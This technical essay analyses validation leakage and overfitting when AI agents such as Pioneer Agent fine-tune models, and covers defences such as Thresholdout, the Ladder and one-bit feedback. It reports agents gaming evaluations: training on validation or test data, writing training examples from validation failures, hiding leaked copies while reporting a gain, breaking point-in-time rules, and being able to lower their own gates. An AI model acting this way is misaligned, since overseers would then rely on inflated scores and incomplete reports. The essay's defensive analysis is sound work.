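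That would be a poor tradeoff for Pioneer Agent, because its 0.96 gate depends on the absolute score. Its items also aren't interchangeable. If a carefully written boundary case moves into the training set, the agent may write similar training examples from it. Restarting from the base model's weights, as Pioneer Agent does, doesn't erase what the agent has read, so the case would no longer be a fair test in a later round.

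Reshuffling the splits makes more sense for tuning settings such as the learning rate on a small pool of similar examples. A program outside the agent would draw the splits and return only a score, and a separate fixed validation set could then compare the best candidates. Where training is quick, fixed cross-validation is simpler. In Schneider and colleagues' analysis, five-fold cross-validation had about 25% lower odds of overtuning than a single fixed split, and the gap between validation and test scores was 2 points smaller. Pioneer Agent's small classifiers train in two to five minutes, so five folds would take at most 25 minutes per candidate.

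These results suggest that random changes of split can improve a search, so such changes alone are less likely to have ruined the AIRA2 runs that lacked the protocol. The agents' own choice of split and their faulty scorers seem more likely causes, but this is only a guess, because small tables differ from day-long competitions.

### When the set itself should change

Wrong labels penalise good models, but correcting them during a search is risky. Suppose a candidate gets 180 of 200 validation items right, and the agent reviews the 20 failures, decides 10 are mislabelled and drops them. The score rises from 90% to 180/190, or 94.7%, with no change to the model. Dropping 13 would be enough to pass a 0.96 gate.

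The score can end up too high even if all the dropped labels really were wrong. Reviewing only the failures can find wrong labels that counted against the model, but not wrong labels that matched its answers, because those items count as successes. A fairer review covers a random sample of all items and is done by someone who can't see the model's answers. Atreja and colleagues handled the mislabelled weather question well by reporting the result both with it (450 of 453) and without it (450 of 452).

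The inputs can change too. If a bank launches a new card, customers start asking questions that last year's validation set doesn't contain. The old set still measures how well a model handles last year's questions, so it is worth keeping alongside a sample of recent ones. If an unchanged model scores as well as before on the old set but worse on the new sample, the questions have become harder for it.

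A validation set can also stop being useful. After a long search, its scores may no longer predict performance on fresh items of the same kind, or all good candidates may score so high that only noise separates them. Because labelled examples are scarce, developers may want to move retired items into the training set. They then can't use those items to validate any model trained on them.

Each of these changes creates a new measurement, and scores from before and after it aren't comparable. Version numbers deal with this:

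1. Save the items, labels, split, scorer, judge, seeds and gate together as one version, and never edit it afterwards.
2. Record what changed in the next version and why, preferably before anyone sees new scores.
3. Rescore the current model and the best earlier candidates on the new version, which means keeping their weights.
4. Compare scores only within a version.

METR (2026) shows how much rescoring older models can matter. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half of the time. In January 2026 it introduced version 1.1 of this measure, with more tasks and new evaluation software, and rescored older models. The estimated doubling time for task length since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, which METR attributes to lower estimates for older models. If METR had scored only new models with version 1.1, its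 trend would have mixed two scales. Its regularly updated page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, still lists version 1.0, dated March 2025, next to the current version.

### Checking against the previous set

In Pioneer Agent's production mode, the validation set changes with every update because it consists of the deployed model's latest failures. An update could fix these failures but undo earlier repairs. Once a candidate passes on the current set, the agent also scores it on the previous update's set, where the same limit of two regressions (answers that were right before and are now wrong) applies. Atreja and colleagues expect this to ensure that performance never falls from one update to the next.

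The check is useful but doesn't guarantee that. It goes back only one update, so a repair from January that was still intact in February can disappear unnoticed in March, unless the regression set happens to cover it. Each update trains from the base model again and reuses only 10–20% of its predecessor's training data. If the agent picks that share at random, 1–4% of January's examples remain by March. The limit of two regressions also applies to each update separately, so ten updates could break 20 answers. Keeping every earlier set and scoring each candidate on all of them would catch most of these losses, and small models take little compute to run.

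The gate also needs exact wording. Atreja and colleagues say in one place that they accept a candidate with at most two regressions and in another that they reject a candidate with two or more, so the two rules conflict when a candidate has exactly two.

### When the agent can lower its own gate

Letting the agent lower its 96% threshold can save money. On TriviaQA, the agent attributed 89% of the failures to facts that the small model didn't know, so continuing from 48.6% towards 96% would have been wasteful.

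But in production mode, a model that reaches the threshold and stays within the limit on regressions also becomes the new deployment candidate. A model with a true accuracy of 93% has less than a 1% chance of scoring above 0.96 on a 400-item validation set, but a 19% chance of scoring above 0.94. If the agent can choose the new threshold after seeing the scores, it can always set it just below the best one, and that model will reach the threshold however inaccurate it is.

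It is safer to let the agent stop when further training looks pointless and explain why, while someone else controls the gate for accepting a model. The TriviaQA run would then be accurately recorded as failing the gate with a best score of 48.6%. Pioneer Agent also sets its initial target from published results where they exist, which is much less of a problem because the agent doesn't yet have any scores to fit the target to.

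### From 84.9% to 99.3%

Atreja and colleagues' main reported result for the assistant model is a rise from 84.9% to 99.3% on CLINC150, the data set of user requests behind that deployment, but the two figures cover different sets of requests. The old model got 2,546 of all 2,999 requests right (84.9%). The new model's 99.3% is 450 right out of the 453 requests the old model had failed, on which the old model's score was zero by definition.

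A score on past failures can't show what an update has broken. A model that fixed 450 failures and broke 450 other answers would also score 99.3% on those failures, while its accuracy on all 2,999 requests would still be 84.9%. The regression set, a sample of 198 requests that the old model had handled correctly, is evidence that this didn't happen, because the new model got 197 of them right.

Together, the two results give a rough estimate of the new model's accuracy on all 2,999 requests. If it kept 197 of every 198 correct answers, it would get about 2,533 of the 2,546 right, plus the 450 repaired ones, or 99.5%. One error in 198 is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 2.8%, so the total could be as low as 97.5%. The headline figure is about right for these requests, even though the comparison behind it is not valid. Running the new model on all 2,999 would have given an exact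 count.

Two other scores from the same run need similar care. A version trained with LoRA, which saves compute by training only a small set of added weights, also scored 99.3%, but on a quick sample of 150 requests. A later version with 17 extra training examples fell to 98.5%, and the agent rolled it back. If that score was measured on the same 453 requests, the drop was only four answers.

Even with a common denominator, the scores would not show how well the new model handles fresh requests. The agent trained the model on corrected versions of the failures, so the 99.3% partly measures how well it remembers training examples.

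## What keeping a set out of training requires

Leaving the validation items out of the training file prevents only the most obvious leakage. Information about an item can also reach training through a reworded copy, another record from the same customer, an average computed over all the data, or an example the agent writes after reading the model's validation errors.

Small leaks matter more in an agent loop because the agent keeps the highest-scoring candidate, which favours candidates with leaks. Suppose 20 candidates are equally good, chance moves their validation scores independently with a standard deviation of one point, and a leak adds 2.4 points to one candidate's score. The leak raises that candidate's chance of getting the highest score from 5% to about 69%. When it does get the highest score, the agent builds on it.

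SnipVote's *Agentic data science solutions often contain methodological failures* (2026) summarizes an October 2026 study of 220 data-science tasks. Most of the agents' solutions reportedly had at least one methodological fault, such as leakage or improper validation, whichever model and surrounding software produced them. Solutions with leakage also tended to have higher reported accuracy. SnipVote, a digest of AI-written summaries, doesn't give the strength of this link, and differences between tasks could explain part of it. Still, ranking such solutions by reported accuracy will tend to put leaky ones near the top.

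### Training on the items, or on copies of them

When Bertran and colleagues let Claude open the validation files and told it to maximise the score, it trained on validation items. Agents also do this without such instructions. Kasirzadeh (2025), in *Hidden Pitfalls of AI Scientist Agents*, reports that two open-source research systems, Agent Laboratory and AI Scientist v2, looked at test data during training. The remedy is to block the agent's access to the files. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), the agent that improves the model cannot access the test set, and a separate agent computes the score with standard code.

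Atreja and colleagues describe no such barrier for Pioneer Agent. The agent has an unrestricted command line and a shared file system, so keeping validation data out of training depends on its own conduct, and two of its runs leave some doubt about whether it did so.

The best Llama result on ARC-Challenge, 72.6%, came from a recipe that Atreja and colleagues label "R1 CoT + val data", meaning worked reasoning from the model DeepSeek-R1 plus validation data. They don't specify which validation data. ARC-Challenge has official training, validation and test sets, so the agent may have trained on the official validation questions and scored its candidates on the official test set. That would be legitimate, although the test set would then have served as a validation set. If the agent had instead trained on most of the questions it used for scoring, five passes over them would probably have produced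 a score well above 72.6%. The first explanation is therefore more likely, but the paper doesn't confirm it.

HumanEval is a set of 164 programming problems. In the main run, the agent trained the model on problems from a different collection, and the model scored 92.7% on HumanEval. In a separate exploratory run, the agent trained it on 173 of the model's own correct outputs, and it scored 100%. Atreja and colleagues don't say which problems those outputs solved. If they solved HumanEval problems, the model was tested on problems it had trained on, and the 100% can't support the paper's conclusion that a small, clean training set beats a larger one.

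Duplicates shared between training and evaluation data can cause the same problem by accident. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026) introduced five kinds of leakage into eight tabular data sets and measured how much each raised the ranking measure ROC AUC. Duplicates added 1.52 points on average, with a 95% interval of 0.40 to 2.80. Removing duplicates before splitting the data prevents this.

Altered copies are harder to spot than exact ones. In a case from *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026), an agent added 80 examples to a training set of 200, and validation accuracy rose from 71.67% to 75.00%. Eight of the 80 were slightly changed copies of validation records. The agent reported the gain and recommended the larger training set without mentioning the copies. When it had to trace where each record came from, it found the eight, disclosed them and kept the original model. The smallest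 validation set that gives these percentages has 60 items. On a set that size, the gain is two more correct answers, which eight altered copies could easily account for.

### Records that share a person, a document or a period

Items can leak information about each other without looking alike. If a hospital supplies ten scans per patient and someone splits the scans 80/20 at random, 89% of patients will have scans on both sides. A model can then score well by recognising patients. The remedy is to keep all the data from each patient, customer or document on one side. If a hash of the customer's ID decides the side, later records from that customer will go there too.

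The right unit to split by depends on how people will use the model. Splitting by patient tests it on new patients at the same hospitals, while splitting by hospital tests it on new hospitals. *LeakBench* (2026), which tests agents that build clinical prediction models, includes site-level evaluation on data from several hospitals. It also checks for variables that would not yet exist when a doctor needs the prediction. In these cases the agent is allowed to read all the data and the scorer works as intended, so the only fault is the agent's choice of variables.

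*Mining the Design Space of Multi-Agent Workflows* (2026) describes an agent loop that found a leak of this sort while looking for features of a workflow's design that predict its score on puzzles. The loop calculated the average training score for each subgroup of the data, defined partly by the puzzle, and attached that average to the validation and test rows. The predictions looked far better than they should have, apparently because the average reflected how easy the puzzles were rather than how good the designs were. The researchers changed the prompt to ban such averages. Another faulty feature was the number of the round that produced a workflow, which they removed from the data the loop could read. Removing the data is the stronger remedy because it doesn't rely on the agent to obey.

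A model that predicts the future needs a split by time, as in Shin's forecasting experiment, with all training data earlier than the validation period. Each figure is dated by when it became available, not by the date it describes. *BuySideFlow* (2026) tests agents on 408 investment-research tasks with such "point-in-time" rules. The researchers audited 380 runs that reached the right answer and found that 193 had broken those rules. A correct result is therefore weak evidence that an agent followed the rules, and it is safer for the database to withhold later records.

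Labels can also arrive late. If customers have 60 days to report fraud, the labels on the last 60 days of training records depend partly on events in the validation period. Leaving a 60-day gap between the two sets prevents this.

### Preprocessing, stopping times and thresholds

Developers often clean and transform all their data before splitting it. In *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, the most harmful such step was target encoding, which replaces a category, such as a postcode, with the average outcome for that category. If a postcode has one training record and one validation record, the average of the two outcomes reveals the validation label. Target encoding on all the data added an average of 2.42 points of ROC AUC, and choosing features on all the data added 1.93. Both figures are uncertain because they come from only eight data sets. Developers can avoid this leakage by calculating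 every such step from the training set alone and then applying it to the validation set.

People often make this mistake too. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026) cites Kapoor and Narayanan's catalogue of 294 papers with leakage in 17 fields, and says researchers know the fix but rarely apply it in published code. It also discusses SMOTE, a method that creates extra examples of a rare class by blending existing ones. If researchers run SMOTE before splitting the data, it can blend a validation item into a training example.

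MLE-STAR, a machine-learning agent that Google introduced in 2025, has a module that checks a solution's code for data leakage before the code runs, according to Probabl's *The path toward Data Scientist Agents that enterprises can trust in production*. The module corrects data-preparation steps that use held-out data. Code review can catch these faults because they are visible in the script, but it would probably miss a leak in the content of a training file that the agent wrote earlier.

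Separating training and validation data doesn't prevent leaks that come from how the data was generated. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* describes an agent that generated artificial signals from a formula whose parameters differed between classes. The agent then "cleaned" the noisy signals by fitting the same formula, which recovered those parameters. Accuracy rose from 40% to 68.8%, and the agent treated this as support for its method.

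Stopping times and decision thresholds carry less information about the validation items, but the agent still fits them to those items. On XSum, a news-summary task, Pioneer Agent found that quality fell after 750 training steps, and on name extraction it tried a range of thresholds and chose 0.99. Validation sets are partly meant for such choices, and one threshold can't encode much about hundreds of items. Setting a separate threshold for each of 30 intents is riskier because each is fitted to a small sample. An agent can avoid the problem by choosing thresholds on a reserved part of the training set.

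### Training examples written from validation failures

A conventional tuning program receives a score and adjusts a few settings. An agent can also read the questions its model got wrong and write training data about them, so validation questions can leak into training in a way that is hardly possible with a conventional program.

Suppose a validation item reads "my mum only speaks Polish, can you talk to her?", and the model wrongly labels it "translate". The agent reads the failure and adds three training examples labelled "change language":

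- "My dad only speaks Greek, can you chat with him?"
- "My gran only understands Hindi, can you speak to her?"
- "My neighbour only speaks Thai, could you talk to him?"

A search of the training file finds no exact copy of the validation item, but the agent has trained the model on the same item in different words. A correct answer in the next round is therefore weak evidence that the model can handle other implied requests.

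The new examples may still help the model if many customers phrase their requests this way. But the validation score rises by the same amount whether the model has learned the general pattern or only this sentence. If a model gets 360 of 400 validation items right and the agent repairs 30 of the 40 failures, the score rises from 90% to 97.5%, enough to pass a 0.96 gate. If the repairs work equally well on new inputs, true accuracy also rises by about 7.5 points. If they work only 40% as well, it rises by 3 points, to 93%.

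Dividing the validation set before the search can distinguish these cases. The agent is allowed to read the failures in one half, while a program returns only the model's scores on the other. In the second case, the model would score 97.5% on the readable half and about 93% on the hidden half. With 200 items in each half, that difference is about two standard errors, so it would be a strong hint but not proof.

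The Agent Skills guide avoids the problem with a simple rule. Failures on the training queries may guide revisions to a skill's description, and validation results must stay out of that process. The validation set only chooses the best version at the end, which need not be the last one. Even for training failures, the guide advises against copying keywords from the failed queries and recommends addressing the general category they represent. Pioneer Agent is less strict, particularly with deployed models:

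| | Agent Skills | Pioneer Agent, new model | Pioneer Agent, deployed model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Failures that guide changes | Training queries | Validation items | Logged failures, which are also the validation set |
| Validation items in training | No | No, but the agent can write similar ones | Corrected failures go into training |
| Use of validation scores | Choose the best version | Steer every round and stop the search | Steer every round and accept the update |

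When Pioneer Agent builds a new model, it adds examples for each pattern of failure. The amount of leakage depends on how closely these examples resemble the failed items, and Atreja and colleagues don't say how close the resemblance is.

In the SMS Spam run, the agent split 5,574 text messages 80/20 into training and validation sets, and its best initial model made five errors on the validation set. Over three rounds, the agent wrote 26, 12 and 17 training examples aimed at the remaining errors, and the F1 score rose from 0.9834 to 0.9967. F1 equals 2*t*/(2*t* + *e*), where *t* is the number of spam messages caught and *e* is the number of errors, counting both missed spam and false alarms. With about 150 spam messages in the validation set, 0.9967 corresponds to a single error. The agent therefore wrote 55 examples to remove four errors, at least some of which it had analysed. The model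 may also have improved on similar messages, but this score is very weak evidence that it did.

Developers have always studied their models' mistakes, and forbidding an agent to do so would discard useful information. The agent can study mistakes on the training set and leave the validation set unread. Five-fold cross-validation makes this possible by giving every training example a prediction from a model that didn't train on it. However, small training sets yield few mistakes. With 150 examples and 90% accuracy, the agent would have only 15 mistakes to learn from.

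### Pioneer Agent's production mode

With a deployed model, Pioneer Agent reuses failures by design. Production mode works as follows:

1. A scoring program, another language model or a person marks the deployed model's logged answers as right or wrong and supplies corrections.
2. The agent groups the failures by cause and decides which ones training could fix.
3. For each fixable group, it writes new inputs meant to trigger the same error and tries them on the deployed model. Those that fail help to build the training set.
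4. It assembles the training set from corrected failures, hard negatives and, if the deployed model was already fine-tuned, some of its earlier training data.
5. It retrains from the base model and scores the result on all the logged failures and on the regression set.

Atreja and colleagues define the evaluation set as all the failures and draw corrected training examples from those same failures, so a model can pass by memorising the corrections.

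For the virtual assistant, the agent built 1,254 training examples from corrected failures, hard negatives and contrasting pairs. The usual target is for correct input–output pairs to make up 40–60% of the training set, which would be about 500 to 750 examples here, enough to include all 453 failures. The paper's appendices describe a 70/30 split between training and test data, but only for seven scenarios with synthetic logs. For the assistant, they list the 453 failures as the evaluation data and mention no split. Atreja and colleagues don't state that all 453 went into training, but the 450 repairs may largely reflect performance on training items.

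The regression set can't show whether the repairs work on new requests of the kinds that used to fail, because it contains no requests of those kinds.

The synthetic scenarios provide somewhat better evidence. In one experiment on school mathematics, Atreja and colleagues scored several versions of Qwen on 572 test questions, some clean and some with deliberate noise, such as typos or false premises. These figures are percentages correct:

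| Training | All questions | Noisy | Clean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 56.6 | 49.4 | 66.3 |
| Clean examples only | 71.2 | 62.6 | 82.5 |
| Pioneer Agent | 72.2 | 61.7 | 86.2 |

The agent's model scored far better than the untrained one, but only one point better than a model trained on clean examples without repairs. On noisy questions, which resemble the logged failures, it did slightly worse than the model trained on clean examples. The standard error of each overall score is almost two points, so the small differences mean little. School mathematics also differs from sorting requests, where a few confused labels may be much easier to repair.

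Even the 70/30 split may leak a little. The synthetic logs include exact duplicates at a rate of 3% and near-duplicates at 5% to imitate real traffic. A random 70/30 split puts the two members of a duplicate pair on opposite sides 42% of the time, and Atreja and colleagues don't describe keeping pairs together.

A fairer test of the assistant would divide the 453 failures into five parts. Five fresh copies of the agent would each read a different four parts, build a training set from them, and score the resulting model on the remaining part. Each failure would then be used once to test a model, and the copy that built its training set would never have read that failure. The original run cost $3.48, so the whole test would cost about $17. The deployed model could still train on all the corrections afterwards.

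### Checkpoints that have already seen the items

A base model may have seen the benchmark questions in its original training, before the agent tunes it. Pioneer Agent's benchmarks include ARC-Challenge from 2018 and HumanEval from 2021, both public long before Llama 3.2 and Qwen3. Earlier exposure would usually raise the starting score as well as the final one. But Llama's starting score on ARC was only 5.3% because it didn't follow the answer format, so teaching it the format could have let it give any answers it had memorized.

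Such contamination is hard to prove. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) compared models' performance on tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, with their performance on comparable public tasks from the same code repositories. The models were better at finding the relevant files for the benchmark tasks, but the differences were inconclusive. The audit found many ways for contamination to occur but fewer confirmed cases.

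Collecting new items is a more dependable remedy for contamination than trying to detect it. *Incident-Arena* (2026) notes that SWE-bench-Live and SWE-rebench counter contamination by collecting new tasks. A company can do the same with requests it logs after the base model's release.

An agent with web access can also find answers online while it tunes the model. *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems* (2026) notes that some agents search the web for competition solutions, with no reported rule limiting them to solutions for other tasks. It also warns that an agent that carries lessons from one task to the next may carry over information about the answers. Blocking pages about the target task and running tasks in chronological order reduce these risks.

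### Checks to run

The quickest check is to convert all texts to lower case, strip the punctuation, hash them and look for matches between the training and validation sets. A search for near-duplicates can then compare the words that two texts share, but it misses many paraphrases. "How do I say hello in Spanish?" and "Could you give me the Spanish for hello?" share only two of their 13 different words. Word overlap can also be higher between texts that need different labels, such as "Put my reply into Italian" and "Put your replies into Italian", which share three of seven. Comparing embeddings, which represent meaning as lists of numbers, catches more paraphrases, but a person should read the closest matches.

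The same search can reveal training examples that the agent wrote from validation failures. For each training example the agent added after a round, a developer finds the most similar validation item. If the model failed 10% of the validation items but 70% of these nearest items are failures, the agent has probably been imitating the failed items. Some excess is expected even if the agent never used the validation failures, because a weakness that appears in the training set will often appear in the validation set too.

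If the data is split by group, no customer, patient or document ID should appear in both the training and validation sets. If it is split by time, the latest training record should predate the earliest validation record, with any necessary gap between them. *AdaPRA* (2026) also has its checking agent recompute a reported cross-validation score from the saved predictions before accepting it, and look for any single feature that predicts the answer almost perfectly.

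A provenance log should record where each training example came from, who or what wrote it, and which failures the writer had read. Pioneer Agent keeps a useful log of data-set versions, proportions, quality decisions and scores, but it wouldn't necessarily connect an example to the failure that prompted it. In *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), separate audit agents use saved checkpoints and provenance records to prevent test-set leakage and detect forbidden downloads.

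If a language model does the checking, it helps to tell it what kind of fault to look for. *Tampered ML* (2026) planted a flaw in one of two research designs and asked models which design was sounder. On the hardest cases, naming the category of flaw produced the largest additional improvement. It is therefore probably better to ask the model whether any training example came from a validation item than to ask whether the method is sound.

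A canary is an item planted to reveal leakage, such as a random string in the validation files that should never appear in the training data or the agent's logs. The string must be unusual, because common phrases can trigger false alarms. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) searched agents' files and logs for suspicious phrases and got 348 hits over seven tasks, but a human reader found no real leak among them. Agents had used the phrase "ground truth" for their own test cases.

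Another kind of canary can reveal whether an agent is writing training examples to fix validation failures. A developer adds five nonsense requests to the validation set, labels each with a random one of the 30 intents, and leaves them out of the reported score. A model that has learned nothing about these requests will match three or more of the labels only about once in 2,800 tries. An agent that reads validation failures will keep seeing them, and if it writes training examples to fix them, later models will start to match the labels. If later models keep failing on them, that is weaker evidence that the agent isn't fixing validation failures, because it may have recognised the bad labels and left them alone, as Pioneer Agent did with the mislabelled weather question.

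## Limiting what the score reveals, and reserving data for the final check

Even if no validation item reaches training, the agent learns something about the items from its scores. A candidate can overfit a validation set only through what the agent has learned about it, so developers can limit overfitting by limiting what each score reveals. They can also let the agent learn freely from one set and keep another for the final check.

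### Counting the possible messages

Suppose an agent learns about the validation set only through a message, such as a list of scores, and there are *M* possible messages. If everything else is fixed, including the training data, instructions and random seeds, each message leads to one candidate. The agent must then end up with one of at most *M* candidates, and someone could in principle list them all before drawing the validation set.

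If *M* is small, all these candidates will probably have validation scores close to their true performance. More exactly, with probability at least 1 − *δ* over the draw of *n* validation items, the gap between score and true performance is, for every candidate on the list, at most

*ε* = √(ln(2*M*/*δ*)/(2*n*)).

This is the description-length theorem, which Bertran and colleagues credit to Dwork and colleagues. The proof is short:

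1. Take one candidate from the list. The validation set played no part in defining it, so its score is an average of *n* independent results between 0 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far such an average strays, says that the score misses the true performance by more than *ε* with probability at most 2·exp(−2*nε*²).
2. The probability that at least one of the *M* candidates misses by that much is at most the sum of their separate probabilities, 2*M*·exp(−2*nε*²). This step is called the union bound.
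3. Setting that sum equal to *δ* and solving for *ε* gives the formula.
4. The agent's actual candidate is somewhere on the list, so the margin covers it too.

The theorem holds for any agent, including one that tries to cheat, if the message is its only source of information about the validation set. With 1,000 validation items and *δ* = 5%, the margin is 4.3 percentage points if the agent learns nothing, 7.3 if it learns 10 bits and 19 if it learns 100. An accuracy score on 1,000 items has 1,001 possible values, or about 10 bits, so ten full scores are enough to raise the margin to about 19 points.

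### Thresholdout

An agent can always score a candidate on the training set. Dwork and colleagues designed Thresholdout to check that score against the validation set and reveal more only when the two disagree. The developer chooses a threshold *T*, a noise level and a budget *B*. A program outside the agent then handles each candidate as follows:

1. If the budget has run out, it refuses to answer.
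2. It scores the candidate on both the training set and the validation set.
3. It compares the difference between the two scores with *T* plus some random noise.
4. If the difference is smaller, it returns the training score, and the agent learns only that the two sets roughly agree.
5. If the difference is larger, it returns the validation score with fresh noise added, and lowers the budget by one.

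The noise limits how much any single validation item can affect the answers, a property known as differential privacy. Hardt (2015) explains in *The reusable holdout* that this suits an adaptive search because the protection weakens only gradually as answers accumulate, even when each answer determines the next question.

Dwork and colleagues tested the method on artificial data with nothing to learn. They gave 20,000 records 10,000 random features each, labelled every record by coin toss, and split the records equally into a training set and a validation set. A simulated analyst looked for features that correlated with the label in the same direction on both sets, kept those with the strongest correlations on the training set, and combined them by vote into a classifier. With 500 features, the classifier scored over 63% on both sets, although its true accuracy was 50%. Because the analyst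 had used the validation set to choose the features, that set could no longer give an independent estimate of the classifier's accuracy.

When the analyst had to go through Thresholdout, with *T* at 4 points, the overfitting disappeared. The reported accuracy could still be off by up to 4 points, because the program returns the training score whenever the two sets agree that closely. In a second experiment, 20 of the features carried a weak signal, and the analyst still found a good classifier. (A vote among exactly those 20 would be right about 61% of the time.)

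The mathematical guarantee is much weaker than these results suggest. Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment used lower settings than the proof requires. One budget they derive allows *τ*²*n* disagreements, where *τ* sets the noise level and *n* is the number of items. With 10,000 items and *τ* = 0.05, that is 25 disagreements, but the proven margin for a single answer at 95% confidence is then over 100 points, which guarantees nothing. No other value of *τ* brings the margin below 65 points. A developer could instead divide the 10,000 items into 25 separate sets of 400 and get 25 fresh estimates, each accurate to within 5 points at 95% confidence.

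Hardt writes that the number of safe uses grows roughly as the square of the set's size, referring to a second budget formula. With the constant in the proof and *τ* = 0.05, this second formula allows more disagreements than the first only when the set has more than about 3 million items.

Thresholdout also seems poorly suited to fine-tuned language models. A model that has memorised much of its training set might score 99% on that set and 90% on the validation set, so nearly every candidate would use up some of the budget.

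### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's Ladder works without a training score. The developer chooses a step size *η*. If a candidate's validation score beats the best published score by more than *η*, the program publishes the new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of *η*. Otherwise it repeats the old best, so the agent can't tell how far the candidate fell short.

The published score can rise by *η* only about 1/*η* times, so most rounds repeat the previous score. A list of the rounds in which the score rose, with the new values, therefore describes the whole history. Blum and Hardt show that this list takes at most (1/*η* + 2)·log₂(4*k*/*η*) bits for *k* submissions. With the best choice of *η*, the worst-case error grows as the cube root of log(*kn*)/*n*, whereas the error with ordinary scores can grow as √(*k*/*n*). They also prove that no scoring method can reduce the worst-case error below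 the order of √(log *k*/*n*), even if nobody adapts to the scores.

The guarantee is still loose at ordinary sizes, with a margin of about 16 points at best for 10,000 items and 500 submissions. In practice the Ladder does much better. Blum and Hardt tested a version that sets its own step size, publishing a new score only if the improvement exceeds one standard error of the difference between the two candidates on the same items. The majority-vote attack, which strongly inflated ordinary scores, had little effect on this version, even after they adapted the attack to it. Each lucky list raises the score that the next one must beat, so only about log *k* of *k* random lists ever produce a visible improvement.

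The Ladder also did little harm to honest participants. When Blum and Hardt used it to rescore the 1,785 submissions from the photo-quality competition, the only changes among the top ten were between fifth and eighth place, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

Giving each team its own Ladder works only if nobody submits from several accounts. Pioneer Agent's sub-agents share a file system and can read one another's notes, so they would all have to use the same Ladder.

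### One bit per candidate

In Bertran and colleagues' one-bit scheme, the agent never sees a number, only whether each candidate beat the best one so far. The developer fixes the limits before the search, in their case 50 submissions and 7 improvements. The first submission always counts as an improvement, because there is nothing to beat. The history up to the *j*-th improvement therefore depends only on which *j* − 1 of the other 49 submissions were also improvements, which gives *N* = C(49, *j* − 1) possibilities. Dividing *δ* = 5% equally among the seven improvements and applying the theorem with *n* = 5,000 gives a margin of

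√(ln(2*N* × 7/0.05)/10,000).

| Improvement | Possible histories | Margin (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1st | 1 | 2.4 |
| 2nd | 49 | 3.1 |
| 3rd | 1,176 | 3.6 |
| 5th | 211,876 | 4.2 |
| 7th | 13,983,816 | 4.7 |

If the agent saw full accuracy scores instead, there would be 5,001^49 possible histories before the last candidate, and the same theorem would give a margin of 20.5 points. Splitting the 5,000 items into 50 fresh sets of 100 would give a margin almost as wide, 19.5 points. One-bit feedback is therefore clearly better than splitting the data, while Thresholdout with its proven constants is not.

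The margins are even smaller for accurate models. Hoeffding's inequality assumes the worst case, an accuracy near 50%, where chance affects the score most. For a CIFAR-10 model that scored 94%, a more precise calculation puts the true accuracy between 2.5 points below the score and 2.0 points above it. Across the five classification tasks, Bertran and colleagues report margins of 0.6 to 2.5 points. Since all the margins hold at once, a later candidate is almost certainly better than an earlier one if its interval lies entirely above the earlier one's.

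Limiting feedback to one bit does not seem to have hurt the agents' results. Bertran and colleagues ran each of their eight tasks three times with full scores and three times with one-bit feedback. They report that the one-bit agents matched or slightly exceeded the others on the test set in all eight tasks, and elsewhere call the final results "comparable or identical". They attribute this to agents mostly choosing between quite different strategies, whose effects are large enough to show up in a single bit.

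Three runs per condition give good evidence against a large loss, but they don't show that less feedback helps. The agents also had at least 20,000 training examples in each classification task, so they could hold some out and calculate detailed scores themselves. An agent that fine-tunes a classifier on 150 examples has far fewer to hold out, so not being given detailed scores might hurt it more.

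A gate can reveal even less if it tells the agent only whether a candidate has scored above 0.96, and the search ends at the first pass. Every answer before then is the same "no", so adapting to the answers gives the agent no advantage. On 400 items, a candidate with a true accuracy of 90% has about a 2 in a million chance of passing. The chance that any of 26 such candidates passes is therefore at most about 1 in 20,000, however the agent chooses them.

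### What restricted feedback costs

The most obvious drawback of one-bit feedback is that it makes debugging harder. When Pioneer Agent's evaluation left out the system prompt, accuracy fell to 11%, which is low enough to suggest that something is broken. A result of "not better" would have looked like an ordinary failed idea. A faulty scorer that awards a perfect score is also harder to notice, because the agent would see one improvement and then no more. Agents that get only one bit therefore need another set for debugging.

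The developer can keep a private log of the full scores. But if someone reads the log during the search and changes the agent's instructions, the scores have reached the agent by another route, and the calculated margin no longer applies. The margin also doesn't apply if the developer chooses the limits on submissions and improvements after seeing the results.

The theorem depends on the agent having no other information about the validation items. An agent whose training data included a public benchmark may have learned some of the answers, and so may a pretrained model that it downloads and fine-tunes. Bertran and colleagues therefore banned pretrained models for the ImageNet task. The items must also be independent, so each minimal-edit pair should count as one item towards *n*.

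The largest drawback of one-bit feedback for Pioneer Agent would be losing the failed items, which it reads to decide what to change. It could use one-bit feedback only if it had a separate set of mistakes to read.

### Searching, choosing and reporting

A single validation set often serves three purposes that need different data. Searching requires examples that show what is going wrong, selecting a winner requires a fair comparison between a few good candidates, and reporting requires a score that did not influence the choice. The search and selection sets below are both validation sets, while the report set is a test set.

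| | Search set | Selection set | Report set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the agent may see | Items, labels and scores | At most one bit per candidate | Nothing |
| How often a program scores it | Every round | Once per finalist, or within a fixed budget | Once |
| What determines its size | The variety of mistakes to find | How close the finalists are | How precise the claim must be |

The search set can be fairly small, and its scores can be somewhat inflated, as long as they help the agent find useful changes. Cross-validation on the training set can replace it. The selection set has to be large enough to detect small differences between finalists. If only one of two finalists is correct on 6% of items, the standard error of the difference between their scores is √(0.06/*n*), so a two-point difference equals two standard errors at 600 items. The winner's score on this set will still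 be slightly too high because it was the best of several.

AIRA2 used separate data for searching, choosing the winner and reporting the final score, but choosing on separate data made only a marginal difference there. When labelled examples are scarce, it therefore makes sense to use the same data for searching and choosing, and to set aside the report set first. With 1,000 labelled examples for a classification task, a developer might give the agent 600 for training and searching and keep 400 for the report. Pioneer Agent typically trains classifiers on only 100 to 200 examples, so 600 would leave plenty for the search.

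The developer should move the report set out of the agent's reach before the search begins. If the winning candidate scores poorly and the agent tries again after seeing the score, the report set has become a validation set. Telling the agent only that the candidate failed does much less damage because, by the same reasoning as for the gate, allowing a second attempt at most doubles the chance that a bad candidate passes.

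Retraining the winning model on all the data, including the report set, might improve it slightly. But the reported score would belong to the earlier version, and no unused items would be left to test the new one.

### What a small report set can support

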